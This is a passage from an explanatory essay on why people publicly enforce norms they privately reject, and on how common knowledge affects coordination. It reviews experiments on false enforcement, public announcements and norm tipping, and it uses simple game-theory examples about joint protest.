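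In a second study, 76 students rated a deliberately meaningless text by the physicist Alan Sokal, which the researchers attributed to a Harvard philosopher. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4, while those who rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, gave it an average of 2.73. Students who had joined in the praise graded a lone critic below the other readers in public, as in the first study, but gave the critic and the others about the same grades in private.

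The third study tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. Forty-five students read about someone who had publicly praised the Sokal text, then guessed what that person privately thought of it. Their average guess was 7.73 out of 10 if the person had also given a critic of the text a low mark, and 6.31 if the person had marked everyone equally.

### How strong is this evidence?

The difference between public and private grades is hard to explain if conformists simply believed what the group told them. But the samples were small, and the main comparison in the wine study involves 27 conformists split between two conditions. The researchers also inferred conformists' private attitudes instead of asking about them, partly from a separate test in which 17 people, tasting without group pressure, rated the two identical wines about the same on average. Individual ratings vary, however,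 and 11 students in the main experiment preferred the *second* wine even though the group had condemned it, so some of the 27 may have honestly preferred the first. Such preferences can't explain the effect of making grades public, because the researchers assigned students to the two conditions at random, but they make it unclear how many conformists were enforcing a judgement they rejected.

Participants' doubt about their own judgement may also have mattered. In a pilot with 18 people, the simulated tasters praised the wine that contained vinegar, and participants did not go along. Willer and his co-authors suggest that, without stronger pressure, people may enforce a false judgement only if they are somewhat unsure that it is false. Being unsure about a wine is different from detesting a rule, so the experiments may not show how people behave under a norm they strongly oppose.

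The motive is also uncertain. Students who graded in public believed that the others would grade them afterwards. They could have favoured the majority to get good grades in return, without caring whether they seemed sincere. Enforcement also required no sacrifice from them. Willer and colleagues expect people to enforce a norm less when doing so requires sacrifice, although the sacrifice might also make them seem more sincere.

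How sincere enforcers look seems to depend on whether anyone asked for their opinion. In *Faking It Is Hard to Do* (Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, 2017), American adults read online about six students discussing a campus alcohol ban. Five publicly opposed the ban and one supported it. An administrator then announced that two of the six had supported it in an anonymous questionnaire, so one of the five had been pretending. The open supporter hinted that he knew who it was. Readers rated how likely a particular one of the five was to have privately supported the ban, from 1 (very unlikely) to 10 (very likely).

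| What happened | Student who criticised the supporter | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to judge the others | 4.62 | 6.74 (same student, but judged all views equally valid) |
| Spoke up unprompted | 6.02 | 3.83 (the four who stayed silent) |
| Spoke up unprompted, with no hint of exposure | 4.49 | 4.26 (the four who stayed silent) |

In Kim and Zuckerman Sivan's experiment, people read a story about a student who criticised a dissenter. When someone had asked for the student's judgement, refusing to criticise would have looked like agreement with the dissenter, so his criticism seemed sincere. When nobody had asked, he could safely have stayed silent, so readers wondered why he had gone out of his way to attack. They were suspicious only if he had reason to fear exposure. The researchers infer that people may often hold back from enforcing norms. But the readers were judging a story from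 outside, so the experiment doesn't show whether people at risk of exposure would keep quiet.

This is a problem for the explanation Centola and colleagues give for their cascades. The agents in their simulation press their neighbours unprompted, to avoid exposure. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan found that enforcement backfires under those conditions. Willer and colleagues asked all their participants for grades, so their results fit settings where people must evaluate one another. Honour codes can create such settings, but part of the pressure then comes from an institution, and Centola and colleagues wanted to know whether a norm could spread without one.

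People sometimes enforce norms even when doing so makes them look suspicious. During China's Cultural Revolution, students accused officials and one another of disloyalty to Mao, and the accusations often made others doubt the accusers' own loyalty. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan do not settle why the accusations continued, but suggest that people in such situations may not know the risks or weigh them carefully.

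## Is it enough for each person to learn the truth about the others?

In Kuran's model, people who discover that others share their discontent still wait if they expect those others to stay loyal in public. *Rational Ritual* (2001), by the political scientist Chwe, examines what else they would need to know. It begins with coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if enough others do. *Elevating Common Knowledge* (Chwe 2015) gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to a rally. She needs to know that other people have heard about it. Those people also need to know that others have heard, so she needs to know that they know this, and so on.

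### Knowing, and knowing that others know

A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If everyone merely knows it, philosophers call it mutual knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who all arrive at class knowing the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. If one student then says it aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but they all learn that the others know.

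An old puzzle shows how announcing something everybody knows can change what people do. Two guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both know that at least one guest is messy. The cook announces that at least one guest is messy, and says he will keep ringing a bell until every messy guest has wiped her face. At the first ring neither moves, because each thinks the cook may mean the other. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped her own at the first ring, so at the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have worked out from the other's failure to move that her own face was messy.

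### Two people and a protest

Suppose Anna and Ben would each like to protest, but only together. Protesting together is worth 1 to each of them, protesting alone is worth −3, and staying at home is worth 0. If Anna thinks Ben will come with probability p, protesting is worth p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 to her on average. This is above 0 only if she is more than 75 percent confident that he will come.

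Now suppose each of them gets a private letter truthfully saying that the other would like to protest. Anna doesn't know whether Ben got one too, and puts the chance at 60 percent. If he didn't, she expects him to stay at home, because he wouldn't know that she was willing. She is therefore at most 60 percent confident that he will come, so she stays at home. Ben reasons in the same way, so neither protests, even though each knows that the other would like to.

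A second letter, telling each that the other received the first, doesn't solve the problem. Once Anna receives hers, she knows that Ben knows she is willing. But if Ben hasn't received his, he still thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that she got her first letter, so he stays at home. If Anna thinks there is a 60 percent chance that he received his second letter, she stays at home too. A third letter would leave each with the same doubt about whether the other had received it.

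If both of them hear an announcement while in sight of each other, this doubt disappears at every step, because no letter could have gone missing. Anna's confidence can then rise well above 75 percent, but it doesn't have to, since each is still better off staying at home if they expect the other to do so. An announcement that also gives a time and place makes it easier for both to expect a protest.

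Strict common knowledge isn't always necessary either. Private letters are enough if it is common knowledge that nine in ten arrive and each person expects the other to act on a letter, because each person who receives one is then 90 percent confident that the other will act.

### Ceremonies, advertisements and friends of friends

Chwe uses this reasoning to explain why so many ceremonies take place in public and why people often sit in a circle for them, where everyone can see the others watching. He also applies it to Apple's decision to advertise the Macintosh during the Super Bowl, the most popular television broadcast in the United States. The Macintosh was not compatible with other personal computers, so buying one made more sense if many other people did too. Viewers knew that a huge number of other potential buyers were watching the advertisement.

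If Chwe is right, companies should be especially keen to advertise on popular programmes when a product's value depends on how many others use it. In *Rational Ritual* he reports that sellers of such products favour popular programmes and pay more per viewer to advertise on them. This fits his theory, although a company might pay extra to reach people who watch little else.

He also argues that in social networks, acquaintances in different circles are good at spreading news, but close friends who all know one another are better placed to know what the others know. Suppose Anna, Ben, Carl and Dora all want to protest, but each will go only if certain that at least two others will. Friends know each other's wishes, and all four know who is friends with whom. If their friendships form a ring, Anna knows that Ben and Dora are willing, but she doesn't know about Carl, Ben's other friend. If Carl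 were unwilling, Ben could not be certain of two companions and would stay at home. Anna therefore can't be certain that Ben will go. The others face the same difficulty, so nobody goes.

If Anna were friends with Carl instead of Dora, there would still be four friendships, but Anna, Ben and Carl would all be friends with one another. Each would know that all three are willing and that the other two know it, so they could go together. In Centola and colleagues' simulation, clustered ties helped by concentrating pressure rather than knowledge.

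In *Rational Ritual*, a review of Chwe's book of the same name, Rouchier objects that people can find out what others think by asking them, and that activists often need only a small group to begin. She also thinks Chwe can explain events only after they have happened, because he neglects a society's existing history and symbols. Asking is dangerous where someone might inform the police, but her objection is a good one in less threatening settings. It suggests that people will most often lack common knowledge where frank conversation is risky or embarrassing.

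### Three situations that look alike

When members of a group keep up a practice they dislike, an observer can't tell from their behaviour what they believe about each other. Anna might stay at home for any of the reasons in this table.

| Situation | What Anna thinks | What could change her behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Ben is content with things as they are (he isn't) | Learning what Ben really wants |
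| Missing common knowledge | Ben wants change, but may not know that I do | An announcement they both hear |
| Costly first move | We both know that we both want change, but he will probably stay at home | A smaller penalty, a larger benefit or a joint commitment |

Learning the truth about Ben may only move Anna from pluralistic ignorance to missing common knowledge, as the private letters did. It can also be hard to tell which of the two a story illustrates. Centola and colleagues connect Andersen's tale of the naked emperor with pluralistic ignorance. The psychologist Steven Pinker uses it to illustrate common knowledge, the subject of his 2025 book *When Everyone Knows That Everyone Knows...*. In his summary of the book, Next Big Idea Club's *From Game Theory to Gossip*, the boy says only what every onlooker can already see, but now everyone knows that everyone else knows it. The boy's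 remark works in both versions because he makes it in public. If he had whispered it to each subject separately, he might have corrected their beliefs about the emperor without telling them anything about what the rest of the crowd thought.

When acting first is risky, even an announcement may not change what people do. If protesting alone were worth −0.5 instead of −3, Anna would need to be only about 33 percent confident that Ben would come. But real enforcement can make even a joint protest worse than staying at home. If the police punished joint protests too, so that protesting together was worth −1, Anna would stay at home even if she were certain that Ben would come.

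Chwe's account of footbinding in China, which draws on the political scientist Gerry Mackie, seems to involve more than common knowledge. Families bound their daughters' feet because other families did, and a daughter with unbound feet would have had great difficulty marrying. Reformers founded societies whose members publicly pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The practice ended within a generation after lasting more than 1,000 years. Chwe says the pledge helped make the new norm common knowledge. It also gave members' daughters a supply of possible husbands, so families risked less by stopping.

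### Groups that escape and groups that don't

In *"Everybody's doing it"*, Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020) tested whether laboratory groups would abandon a norm that had become bad for them. None of eight groups did when participants were uncertain about each other's preferences, but all eight groups with full information did, as did all eight whose members could use an anonymous message board.

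This is strong evidence that uncertainty about others can keep a bad norm in place. But it doesn't isolate the effect of common knowledge, because the researchers gave everyone the information. Participants learned what the others wanted and could also expect the others to have learned it. Separating the two effects would have required informing each participant without revealing that the others had the same information.

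Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) found that full information is not always enough in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2021. They studied 1,020 students, mostly in groups of 20. In each round, a computer paired the students at random and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. The computer then gradually switched students to earning more from green, until nearly all preferred it. All the students knew how this process worked, so they had no reason to think the others would go on preferring blue.

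However, students who chose a different colour from their partner paid a penalty, and it was larger the more people in the group chose the partner's colour. The first students to try green therefore lost the most. The researchers calculated a tipping threshold, which is the share of the group that must have switched before it pays to follow, even for someone who doesn't expect to speed up the change:

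tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × b/c

Here b is the benefit of choosing the colour one prefers, and c is the largest possible penalty. The threshold is 43 percent if b is 14 percent of c, and 30 percent if b is 40 percent of c. Some students may switch before the threshold is reached because they hope to bring the change forward. In the researchers' model, when the threshold is 43 percent, a student is willing to switch first only if she expects her switch to bring the change forward by about six rounds. When the threshold is 30 percent, one and a half rounds are enough.

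| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students chose the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |

The first three rows show that payoffs can determine whether a well-informed group changes. Payoffs probably also explain why the fully informed groups in Smerdon and his co-authors' experiment all escaped the bad norm, while those in Andreoni and colleagues' baseline condition did not. Smerdon and his co-authors found that a bad norm persists only if the pressure to conform is strong enough. But the two experiments differed in other ways, so the comparison within Andreoni and colleagues' study is better evidence that payoffs matter.

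When students could choose the penalty, those who still preferred blue set it high at first. Students who preferred green then raised it too, apparently to avoid the losses of a messy transition. This resembles false enforcement, but the students had no need to look sincere.

The poll and the public information helped without changing the payoffs. *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, a later summary by Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, puts the combined total for these two conditions at ten of 12 groups, one more than the working paper. The students already knew that most of the group would come to prefer green, so the poll probably helped mainly by giving them a moment at which to expect others to switch. It may also have told them something new, since they had known only the odds, not how many in their own group had changed preference.

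### Isolating common knowledge

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, varied what people knew about each other's knowledge while keeping the payoffs the same. Pinker was one of the co-authors. Participants played a butcher or a baker. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small, certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. As APS's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* describes the experiment, the bakers learned that day's hot dog price in one of four ways:

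- **Private knowledge:** a messenger told the baker the price, and the baker didn't know whether the butcher had heard it.
- **Shared knowledge:** the baker also knew that the butcher had heard the price, but the butcher didn't know that the baker had.
- **Shared knowledge, one level deeper:** the butcher knew that the baker had heard the price, but didn't know that the baker knew the butcher had heard it too.
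- **Common knowledge:** a loudspeaker broadcast the price to both.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15 percent of people tried to cooperate when they had private knowledge, 50 percent when they had shared knowledge and 85 percent when they had common knowledge. The jump from 50 to 85 percent matters most here, because people with shared knowledge already knew that their partner had heard the price. Still, half of the people with shared knowledge took the risk, so people don't insist on common knowledge as strictly as the theory might suggest. The stakes were also small, and nobody faced punishment for acting alone.

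De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, suggest that people treat an openly witnessed event as a shortcut to common knowledge. Their participants probably didn't work through an endless series of beliefs. In one study, participants read about two neighbours who saw a car crash together. Their average confidence that a neighbour knew about the crash was 88 percent. For beliefs about beliefs, it fell only from 76 percent at two levels to 73 percent at six. But when one neighbour had learned of the crash without the other's knowledge, 23 percent of participants still judged that beliefs of any depth were justified. People may therefore sometimes act as if they had common knowledge when they don't.

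Chwe also cites Eric Arias's field study of a radio-style soap opera against domestic violence in a rural Mexican community. Listening to it at home on a CD had no significant effect on people's attitudes to violence against women, but hearing it over the village loudspeaker or at a community meeting did. This supports the idea that publicity matters. But Arias measured attitudes, which a person can change without waiting for anyone else, so the study does not directly test Chwe's argument about coordination.

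### When a private correction is enough

Some actions don't depend on others acting at the same time. Before the 2016 American presidential election, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin offered online participants money to authorise a donation to a strongly anti-immigration organisation (*From Extreme to Mainstream*, 2017). Participants were less likely to accept if they thought a surveyor might learn of their choice and discuss it with them. This difference disappeared among those who had first received information about Donald Trump's popularity in their state, because they were more willing to accept in public but no more willing in private. The information seems to have changed what people would openly support without changing their private attitudes.

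Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, studied about 500 young married men in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the other men in their session agreed. The researchers told a random half of the men the true share for their session. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Thirty-two percent of the informed men chose the service, compared with 23 percent of the others. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home and 6 percent had interviewed for one, compared with 6 percent and 1 percent of the other wives. Any increase in the number of wives with jobs was too small to distinguish from chance.

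The researchers gave each man this information individually rather than announcing it to the whole session. It could still change his behaviour because he could sign his wife up whether or not other husbands signed up theirs. If he had held back only because he thought his neighbours disapproved, learning that most of them didn't would be enough. It would help less if those neighbours, still mistaken about one another, criticised him anyway to fit in. In that case they would need to hear the figure too.
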